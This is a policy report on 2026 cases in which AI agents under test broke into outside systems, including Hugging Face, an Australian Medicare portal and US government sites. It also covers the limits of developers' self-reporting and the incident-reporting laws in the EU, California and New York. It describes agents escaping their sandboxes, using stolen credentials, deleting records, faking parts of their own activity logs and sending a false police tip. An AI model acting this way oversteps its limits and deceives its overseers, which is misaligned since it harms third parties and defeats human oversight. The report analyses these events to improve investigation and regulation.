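# Independent investigation of security failures that AI developers admit during testing

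## What the developers admitted and why outside investigation is at issue

In 2026 several companies that train advanced AI models admitted that models under test had entered, or tried to enter, other people's computer systems. In the best-known case, in July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. After the break-in was announced, Anthropic searched its own records and found three intrusions. From September, government bodies in Australia and the United States learned that AI models had been active on their websites too. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies that trained the models. Independent investigation means that someone else establishes what happened, whether a regulator, a parliamentary committee, a court, an accident board or an outside expert with access to the evidence.

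The *developer* is the company that trains a model and is responsible for testing it. An *agent* is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. To answer a question about medical spending, an agent may search the web, open a government database, write a short program to sort the results, and try another method if the first one fails. This persistence makes agents useful, but it also led to most of the events below.

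A *test environment*, or sandbox, is the set of computers and network limits within which a model under test should stay. Some test environments have no internet connection, while others let the model fetch software through a controlled server. A *cybersecurity evaluation* measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a common form, the capture-the-flag exercise, in which testers hide secret information on another machine, give the model a fictional scenario, and let it break in by whatever method it finds. Developers run such tests before release to learn which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) explains that developers switch off the filters that would block an attack in the public product, because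 the filters would hide the model's full ability. The model is therefore told to attack when it has the fewest protections around it, which makes it especially important that the test environment contain it.

A *testing incident* is an event in which a model under test or in training acts on outside systems without authorization. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face exploited previously unknown flaws in the server that supplied them with software. Anthropic's models didn't need to exploit a flaw because their test environment had an open internet connection, although their instructions said it had none. Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that built the tests, had misunderstood each other. Other incidents began with ordinary research tasks. In every case, the main evidence is the *run records*, the stored logs of what the agent did, wrote and received, and the developer usually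 holds them.

### The incidents of 2026

For the Hugging Face breach, readers can compare accounts from Hugging Face and OpenAI. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and went to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI said five days later that it was. The best evidence on the Australian case is almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister released in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to build a day-by-day timeline. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) includes the prime minister's first public statement.

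Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* relays reporting by the New York Times, which drew partly on work by Transluce, an AI research organization. In October, Anthropic disclosed a further set of incidents without naming the bodies affected. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* report that some of those bodies then gave their own accounts. The Greek-language *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*, from reporter.gr, gives the Philadelphia police's account at more length.

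There is much less evidence about Meta and Google. Hindustan Times lists both among the developers whose agents have been involved in such incidents, but gives no date, victim or harm for either. The known incidents of 2026, except one in the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, are as follows.

| Testing incident | Date of event | Developer learned | Those affected heard | Public heard | Found by | Known harm | Main accounts |
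|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July; agents online from 8 July | 20 July | 20 July from OpenAI, after Hugging Face had caught the intrusion itself | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced it to its own agents | Agents ran code on 41 production server workers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories | OpenAI; The Record |
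| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI | Agent read non-public program files and settings; OpenAI found no access to patient records | Information Age; Cyprus Mail |
| OpenAI: US government websites | Summer | During its review after the Hugging Face incident | In the weeks before the press reports | Late September | OpenAI; Transluce for the Education Department site | Agent used a login found online to reach public Census data; an attack on the Education Department site failed | Hindustan Times |
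| Anthropic: three organizations | From April | 24 July | 27 July; one still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic | Models took credentials and reached production data; a malicious package ran on 15 systems | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: a fourth intrusion | January | August | By September | September | Anthropic | Model broke into third-party systems; few details | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: false homicide tip | 18 July | 28 September | Week of 5 October | 9 October | Anthropic | Philadelphia police received a false tip, which went to a spam folder | reporter.gr; The Business Times |
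| Anthropic: US visa applications | Not given | Late September | By 9 October | About 9 October | Anthropic | 20 incomplete applications, none processed | NDTV Profit |
| Meta; Google | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Hindustan Times |

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in largely matches Hugging Face's own. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company concluded from these that the agent had gained administrator control over parts of its internal systems and could have changed its private source code, but it found no sign of changes to public models or datasets. OpenAI's list of damage is compatible with that. The two companies linked OpenAI's models to the attack by comparing evidence.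 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. The companies also agree on the agents' goal. OpenAI described models trying to solve a test, and Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Three days before OpenAI recognized that its own models were involved, it had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data.

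In the Australian case, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected more to when and how OpenAI reported the intrusion than to its description of what happened. OpenAI emailed the notice to a mailbox for public tip-offs 84 days after the intrusion and 29 days after its security team had the incident on file. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing OpenAI's own post, reports that the company later conceded it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The Australian side was also slow, as the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

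The government's early assessment also relied on the developer's. On 18 September, officials told the responsible minister, in wording close to OpenAI's email, that there was no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Their security team was still checking the logs to see whether the agent had done anything more. Later reporting cast doubt on a second official reassurance. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported at the time that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had called the agent's contact with three other Australian websites "entirely normal". One of the three belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to Information Age's later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to Medicare.

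### What self-reporting leaves unsettled

Nobody outside the developers can say how many testing incidents there were, and Anthropic's own first count was too low. Its first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In August, while gathering records for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic staff found a fourth intrusion, seven months old, in a set of runs the search had missed. Anthropic then ran a much wider search, which it describes in an alignment assessment published in September. The search covered about 481 million records, and an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. It found no other case of similar or worse severity. Within weeks Anthropic had discovered the false homicide tip and the visa applications, which it ranks as less severe.

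These results do not contradict each other, but they depend on where the developer looked and what it counted as severe. OpenAI's review is larger still, covering "billions" of runs according to Information Age. It too has produced findings in stages, with six further cases in the week before the Medicare news. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI also updated its account of the July attack to include limited use of four accounts on other outside services.

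Even what counts as one incident is unsettled. Anthropic's first three incidents took place over six runs. In May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI treats this as background to the July break-in and has no evidence linking the two. Under the definition above, the May event appears to be a separate testing incident.

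Victims cannot be relied on to reveal these failures, since most of them noticed nothing. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, did not, and neither did the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach in July. Outsiders can sometimes find traces in public records. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of a Portuguese web archive and of a service that scans web addresses. It found two crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts, one on the US Education Department and one on Library and Archives Canada, along with aggressive probing of sites across the federal government and five states. It found no case in which agents obtained non-public information.

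Such traces show what an agent did but seldom whose agent it was. Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*, relaying the Washington Post, notes that Transluce could not tie OpenAI to the activity it found on sites of the Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A developer could check its own run records for a match, but outsiders can do so only if the developer agrees or the law requires it to give them access.

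The record is better on missed warnings because OpenAI supplied it. On 8 May an agent with an impossible task tried and failed to get out through the software server. By 26 May agents had succeeded, and around that time an internal team saw forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked the server out, responders discovered that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it knew of and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day, and within a week they had got into Hugging Face's systems.

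Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The remaining dispute is about what particular people knew and decided. OpenAI writes that the significance of the agents' messages to one another was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for detecting incidents. Testing this claim about what those managers knew in early July would take their emails and testimony. OpenAI's narrative of those days does not identify who approved the restart or on what grounds, and the company has left its handling of such incidents to a separate internal review.

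The cause of the intrusions is the hardest thing to establish, and Anthropic publicly changed its explanation. On 30 July it judged the three intrusions closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had treated real systems as part of a simulation. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed two tendencies in the models. They interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

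The evidence behind the reversal came from resampling, in which researchers return to a chosen point in the run records, change what the model sees, and run it again from there. When they made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package, that it was not in a simulation, its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof.

Resampling also weakened the most reassuring finding in the July report. Anthropic had noted, with due caution, that the newest of the three models stopped once it recognized that its target was real. In most of the reruns that model continued its attack, so the good outcome may have been luck. Anthropic also reported more harm in September than it had in July. It first described stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of one company's production data, then added that the model had downloaded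 user data in bulk and deleted records.

The model, the test set-up and the management each explain part of what happened. Anthropic still holds that the intrusions would not have happened had the test environments been sealed as intended, and it admits that its monitoring had largely overlooked tests in outside firms' environments. How much each factor contributed matters because the remedies differ, and so do the parties who would have to pay for them. The developer alone is responsible for a reckless model, but it shares responsibility with a contractor for a badly sealed test environment.

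Anthropic's corrections went against its own interest, which counts in its favour. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that such revisions do not show that public reporting has failed, but that silent changes would. That seems right as a judgement of candour. But in July no outsider could have shown that the first explanation was wrong, because the experiments that overturned it needed the full run records and the model itself.

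### What independence requires

Calling an investigation independent says little until one knows in which respects. Independence is the degree to which the investigator, and not the developer, controls four things:

- Who appoints the investigator. A developer that chooses its own examiner can also choose the question.
- Who pays. An investigator who hopes for further work from the developer has a reason to be gentle, even with no condition on the fee.
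- Who controls the evidence. The investigator may be able to take run records, internal messages and staff testimony, or may see only what the developer selects.
- Who decides on publication. This covers what comes out and when, and whether anyone can hold back a finding or soften it.

An inquiry can do well on one of these and badly on another. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to examine the Hugging Face attack, assist OpenAI's lawyers and validate findings that OpenAI then published under its own name. OpenAI therefore controlled at least the appointment and the publication. METR's agreement with Anthropic is stronger on evidence, because METR may see records from outside the period of the incidents and employees may give it confidential information. Yet Anthropic chose METR, and both must agree to any extension beyond the first eight weeks. Hugging Face had no obligations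 to OpenAI when it began its own inquiry, but it could not identify the culprit because it had only the traces on its own machines. Control of the evidence probably matters most of the four, because even an independently appointed investigator would, without the run records, be as limited as Hugging Face was on 16 July.

Some victims also want to limit what is published. On 18 September the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would seek an agreement under which OpenAI would make nothing public about the breach without mutual consent. Anthropic left the affected bodies out of its October report at the request of some of them. Both wishes may have been reasonable, since naming a weak system invites further attacks. But a developer and its victim can share an interest in silence, and a third party deciding on publication would have to weigh that interest against the public's.

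An investigation differs from an audit, though people often use the words interchangeably. An investigation is an inquiry into what happened in one event, why it happened, and who could have prevented it. An audit is a periodic check of a developer's practices against a stated standard, whether or not anything has gone wrong. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack would ask why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, while an auditor would check whether OpenAI has a rule for halting tests after an escape and whether its staff follow it. Good audits might make incidents rarer, but Hugging Face could not have learned from a clean audit in the spring who was in its systems in July.

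Some investigations look for causes so that the same thing does not happen again, while others assign blame so that someone pays compensation or faces a penalty. These aims conflict, because engineers who expect a prosecution have good reason to say little. Australia gave both jobs to one taskforce, which is to review how the government handles AI-related incidents and consider whether anyone broke the law. Anthropic instead invoked the "blameless postmortem", a custom among software engineers of studying a failure without faulting individuals. It wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible way to approach repairs, but a company whose records Claude deleted would still want to know how the responsibility divides between Anthropic and Irregular.

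## Duties to report an incident

A reporting duty obliges a developer to tell a public authority about an incident. The developer usually holds the run records and the victims often notice nothing, so a report may be the only way an outside investigator learns about the incident. Yet none of the reporting laws in existence in 2026 clearly covered the incidents that came to light that year. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) find no escape so far that clearly met the threshold in the US state laws, and no federal law that clearly requires a report.

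Without a clear duty to report, the developer decides when to disclose an incident. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside organization's test run, according to Fischer and Presta, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked it for comment. A law that sets a deadline has to specify which events count, when the reporting period starts, how long it lasts, who receives the report, what the report must include and what the penalty is for not reporting. For testing incidents, the question of which events count has mattered most.

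### The European Union's AI Act

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable models, to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and where appropriate to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

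Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its outcome. An incident or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Breaking into another company's computers is not on the list, so an intrusion counts as a serious incident only if it leads to something on the list. The Commission has issued guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidance isn't binding.

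The Act itself gives no number of days. Those come from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The Code's safety and security chapter sets the deadline for a first report according to the type of harm:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
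- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model's copying of its own weights to an outside machine;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations.

The time limit for reporting an incident starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must update the report at least every four weeks. It must submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

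The five-day category is awkward because it covers serious breaches, which the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention. The Code's drafters may have assumed that a serious breach is always a serious incident, or the deadline may apply only to breaches that also lead to one of the four results. A developer that signed the Code would have trouble explaining to the AI Office why it ignored the broader reading, whereas Meta, which didn't sign it, can rely on the Act alone.

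Under the Code, the developer must give the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. It must also describe its response and analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. The Commission has published a template for these reports. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, argues that the reports are valuable because they expose where a developer's earlier evaluations and documentation fell short. An outside investigator would want much the same information. But the reports go to officials, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) notes that the EU rules do not oblige developers to share the lessons routinely across the industry.

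A hacked organization has no obvious way to start this process. According to Help Net Security, the AI Office's general complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. A separate channel accepts them, but only from companies that build their own AI systems on the provider's model. Any other victim can still write to the Commission, but not through a formal complaint procedure.

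Article 73 of the Act contains a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those in critical infrastructure. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticized the draft guidance on that duty for assuming that one system causes one event. Its counterexamples are systems that react to each other, such as the trading programs behind the 2010 "Flash Crash". The same assumption would make testing incidents hard to report. A form with room for one agent and one date could not describe the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined after weeks of escapes and attempted escapes.

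### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer of the most powerful models must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

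- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

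A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed.

Legislators narrowed the reporting duty as part of a bargain. According to a legislative committee analysis reproduced by California Compute (2025), their late changes to the bill limited certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A million dollars is a small sum for a company with revenue in the tens of billions, though a public finding that it had hidden an incident might hurt more.

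A report under SB 53 can be short. It must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Unlike the European Code, SB 53 does not require a root-cause analysis. Members of the public can also report an incident, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley.

The public cannot read the reports, which are exempt from public-records requests, and even the versions shared with legislators and the governor may have trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may also share reports with the federal government and state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security (statutory text published by Counsel Stack). From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services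 must also send the Legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed (California Office of Emergency Services, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

This secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the law works. At a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. If the office has received no reports, an outsider can't tell whether developers had nothing to report or failed to report an incident.

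New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta report that both laws shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially California's definition of an incident. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, she announced that the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred. She also announced that a new office in the Department of Financial Services would oversee developers and that penalties would be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

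An earlier version of the New York bill covered incidents providing "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to a September 2025 report by San Francisco Public Press. The scenarios it listed included a model acting without a user's request and the loss of human control. A spokesman for the bill's state senate sponsor said this could include events that had not yet led to harm. New York then adopted California's narrower definition, so the two states with the best-known AI safety laws now have much the same gap.

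### The White House demand

On 4 October 2026 President Trump established the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Four days later Anthropic told the State Department that a model had submitted visa applications through the department's website. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the Force responded in a statement to Axios that developers must disclose and remedy such incidents as a matter of national security. The statement included no enforcement mechanism or penalty.

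The demand doesn't appear to have a legal basis either. Congress can create a reporting duty, and an agency can do so by rule if Congress has authorized it, but a task force cannot create one by press statement. None of the accounts of the demand cites a statute. Clayton himself seemed to treat the matter as open. MeriTalk (2026) reports that on 17 October he described the reporting process as something the Force still had to develop and pointed to the visa applications as a reason it was considering mandatory requirements.

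In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) nevertheless calls the demand a rare effort by this administration to exert more power over the developers. The developers may well comply, since few companies want to defy the White House over a security incident. The Anthropic case is not evidence of compliance, though, because Anthropic went to the State Department before the Force issued its statement.

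The Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that the meeting began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, was assigned to build a system through which developers would warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The meeting did not cover new laws or rules. That week the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not say how long a delay they meant.

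A day later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the nearest thing to a federal procedure, a document setting out ten practices for companies that train and test AI agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that these include keeping tamper-resistant logs, preserving evidence, reconstructing what the agents did and writing an after-action report. The document also creates channels for sharing incidents with the three agencies. The practices are voluntary, but a developer that followed them would leave a later investigator in a much better position.

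Two later steps have not filled the gap. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which is to be its main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists coordinating civil and criminal enforcement among its tasks, but not receiving incident reports. On 3 December the Force met the companies that had signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. The White House's summary of the meeting did not include a reporting procedure.

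### What the hacked organization must report

Older laws require the organization that was hacked to report the incident. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organization must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of discovering a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. California and other American states also require companies to tell people when a breach exposes their data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts those rules with the lack of any requirement for a developer to tell the public when its model does the hacking.

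The EU's NIS2 directive covers cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. A covered organization must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. Significant incidents include those *capable* of causing severe disruption or considerable damage. EU law therefore already requires some hacked organizations to report potential harm, while the AI Act's definition requires a developer to report only after harm has happened.

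In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require reports to CISA within 72 hours of a substantial incident and within 24 hours of a ransom payment, but only once CISA issues a final rule. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. The rule would require operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents in which they are the victims. It would not create a general duty for AI developers.

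Under all these laws, the reporting deadline runs from when the victim becomes aware of the breach, which is a serious weakness here. Services Australia did not notice the agent in its Medicare portal, so no deadline could start until OpenAI told it. A victim that notices a breach may still not know what attacked it. In July, Hugging Face could report an intruder but not whose model it was. Where the duty covers only personal data, as in Australia's notifiable data breach scheme, a theft of program files may not trigger it.

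### Two incidents under each law

The Hugging Face breach is the most likely to qualify as a reportable incident, because the agents did real damage and both Hugging Face and OpenAI have described it. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its models were involved.

Under the AI Act, two of the four results are easy to rule out. Nobody died or was injured, and the known damage does not include an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Infringement of fundamental-rights obligations is harder to rule out, because data protection is a fundamental right in EU law and the agents took credentials, some of which may have belonged to identifiable people. Serious harm to property is also harder to rule out, because the agents ran code on Hugging Face's production servers and copied private code, and the Act does not define how much damage makes harm "serious".

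Commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act required a report of the breach. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article for the view that the definition arguably excludes the breach. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, also doubts that the Act required a report.

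Because the law defines an incident by its results, it could well cover the first big incident and not the next, as Bastians and Herbosch argue. If the same agents escaped in the same way but attacked a company whose defences held, there would be no harm to property, no infringement of anyone's rights and probably no duty to report. Whether the AI Office heard of the escape would then depend on how good the victim's security was, even though the developer would learn just as much about its models and its test environment either way.

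OpenAI had reported the breach to the AI Office by 8 September, when Hennis wrote about it. The first report was due on 25 July if the Code's five-day deadline applied, or on 4 August if only the category for property and fundamental rights applied. The AI Office later judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. Whether the Act covers models still in testing is a separate question about the Commission's powers.

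California gave a firmer answer. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. He is plainly right about three of the four kinds of incident. No theft of model weights caused a death, no catastrophe occurred, and although OpenAI lost control of its agents, they injured no one.

The deception category is less clear-cut. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question, a narrower exclusion than KQED describes when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking. METR, which examined the incident at OpenAI's invitation, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, and it is not obvious that the test was designed to elicit that. METR published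 its report on 26 August, more than two weeks after Snow had given the state's view.

OpenAI's best reply would probably be that the faked logs did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and that may be correct. But this is a judgement about evidence that OpenAI had and the state, as far as anyone has disclosed, did not. If the category had applied and OpenAI had known about the deception on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August.

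The Medicare case is weaker on every point. The agent read program files and settings but, as far as OpenAI found, no patient records. Nobody has described any injury or lasting disruption. The right to data protection is hard to invoke without personal data, and it is doubtful that harm to an Australian agency could infringe obligations under EU law. Reading the files might count as a "serious cybersecurity breach" under the Code, but only if "serious" is interpreted broadly. In California, the deception category would require evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI, and no public account contains any.

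The table gives the deadlines that would have applied if each incident had qualified. It counts calendar days from 20 July for Hugging Face and from 12 August for Medicare, the date by which OpenAI's security team had the incident on file. If the team knew earlier, the Medicare deadlines would have been earlier.

| Duty | Hugging Face: reportable? | Deadline if so | Medicare portal: reportable? | Deadline if so |
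|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code's 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Disputed | 25 July | Doubtful | 17 August |
| EU AI Act, with the Code's 15 days for harm to property or rights | Disputed | 4 August | Unlikely | 27 August |
| California SB 53, 15 days | No, according to the state | 4 August | Apparently not | 27 August |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, 72 hours | Not yet in force; much the same definition as California | 23 July | Not yet in force; much the same definition as California | 15 August |
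| White House demand of October 2026 | Came after the event | None given | Came after the event | None given |

OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent got in and later than every date in the table. Full compliance with a reporting law would still have left most of that delay, because the deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident or discovers it. On the known dates, the clock would have started on 12 August, after 55 days had passed, so only the last 29 days would have counted toward a deadline.

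The false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, which Hoefer uses to show that an incident involves several separate time periods, follows the same pattern. The police complained of a roughly two-month delay, but nearly all of it came before Anthropic detected the tip. A strict reporting deadline would therefore hardly have helped them, though a duty to search run records promptly might have.

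The European and Californian reports go to public authorities in Europe and California, and neither law requires a developer to tell an organization that its model has hacked it. OpenAI could have reported promptly to both sets of authorities without telling Services Australia. None of the duties in the table would have directly addressed the Australian government's complaint about how and when it found out.

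OpenAI said it delayed because it was validating and investigating the facts. That explanation would also be weaker under the European Code, which separates the first report from later updates and the final analysis, so a developer can report what it knows within days and correct it afterwards.

### Near misses

Under all the AI-specific definitions above, a developer usually has no duty to report an incident until somebody has suffered serious harm. The main exception is California's deception category, which has a demanding condition. Waiting for harm is the central flaw in the design, because a warning about a failed safeguard is most useful before the failure does damage. OpenAI had such warnings from early May, when an agent first tried to escape, until days before the Hugging Face break-in, but it had no obvious duty to report any of them outside the company.

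A regulator that heard about the incident in May could have asked what OpenAI had changed before restarting the tests, though the regulator might have done nothing useful with the information. It would also have had a dated report to compare with OpenAI's later account of what its managers knew.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the definitions in the federal practices of October. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep it under human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident but made one imminent or reasonably foreseeable. By these definitions, the successful escapes in May look like control incidents and the earlier failed attempt looks like a near-miss.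 The visa applications and the false tip would probably qualify too, since the agencies' own examples include unauthorized communications with outside parties.

This definition depends heavily on the word "uninstructed". If an attacker plants instructions on a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not primarily a control incident. That is sensible if the aim is to study models that depart from their task unprompted. But a developer would have to determine whether an action was instructed before it knew whether to report it, and Anthropic's revised explanations show that establishing the cause can take months.

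GovAI recommends making near-miss reports mandatory and extending the duty to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants rules on which data developers must preserve. A report about an escape is of limited use if the company has deleted the run records needed to check it.

OpenAI now wants SB 53 widened to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Because of the word "could", the requirement would cover some failed attempts. The Hugging Face incident would clearly be covered, and the Medicare incident probably would be. The visa applications and the police tip would not, because the models used public forms and did not get past any security controls. The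 proposal as quoted also concerns monitoring, which a company can do without reporting what it finds.

However, wider definitions might flood the recipient with reports. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Developers may respond to a vague duty by reporting everything to avoid accusations of hiding something, and an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss the important one. As an indication of scale, the automated first pass of Anthropic's wide search flagged millions of records, and no emergency-management office could read even a small fraction of those.

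But those were raw flags, and Anthropic has disclosed only four serious intrusions. Completed intrusions into other people's systems seem rare enough for a regulator to receive a separate report on each. The concern about too many reports is therefore a strong argument against requiring developers to report every attempt by an agent to leave its test environment, but a weak one against requiring them to report every completed intrusion.

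The law could treat these events differently. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries. It treats how far a risk has materialized as a separate design choice from who reports, who receives the report and whether reporting is mandatory. It also discusses how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together. NIS2 already has a similar arrangement, in which organizations must report significant incidents and may report near misses.

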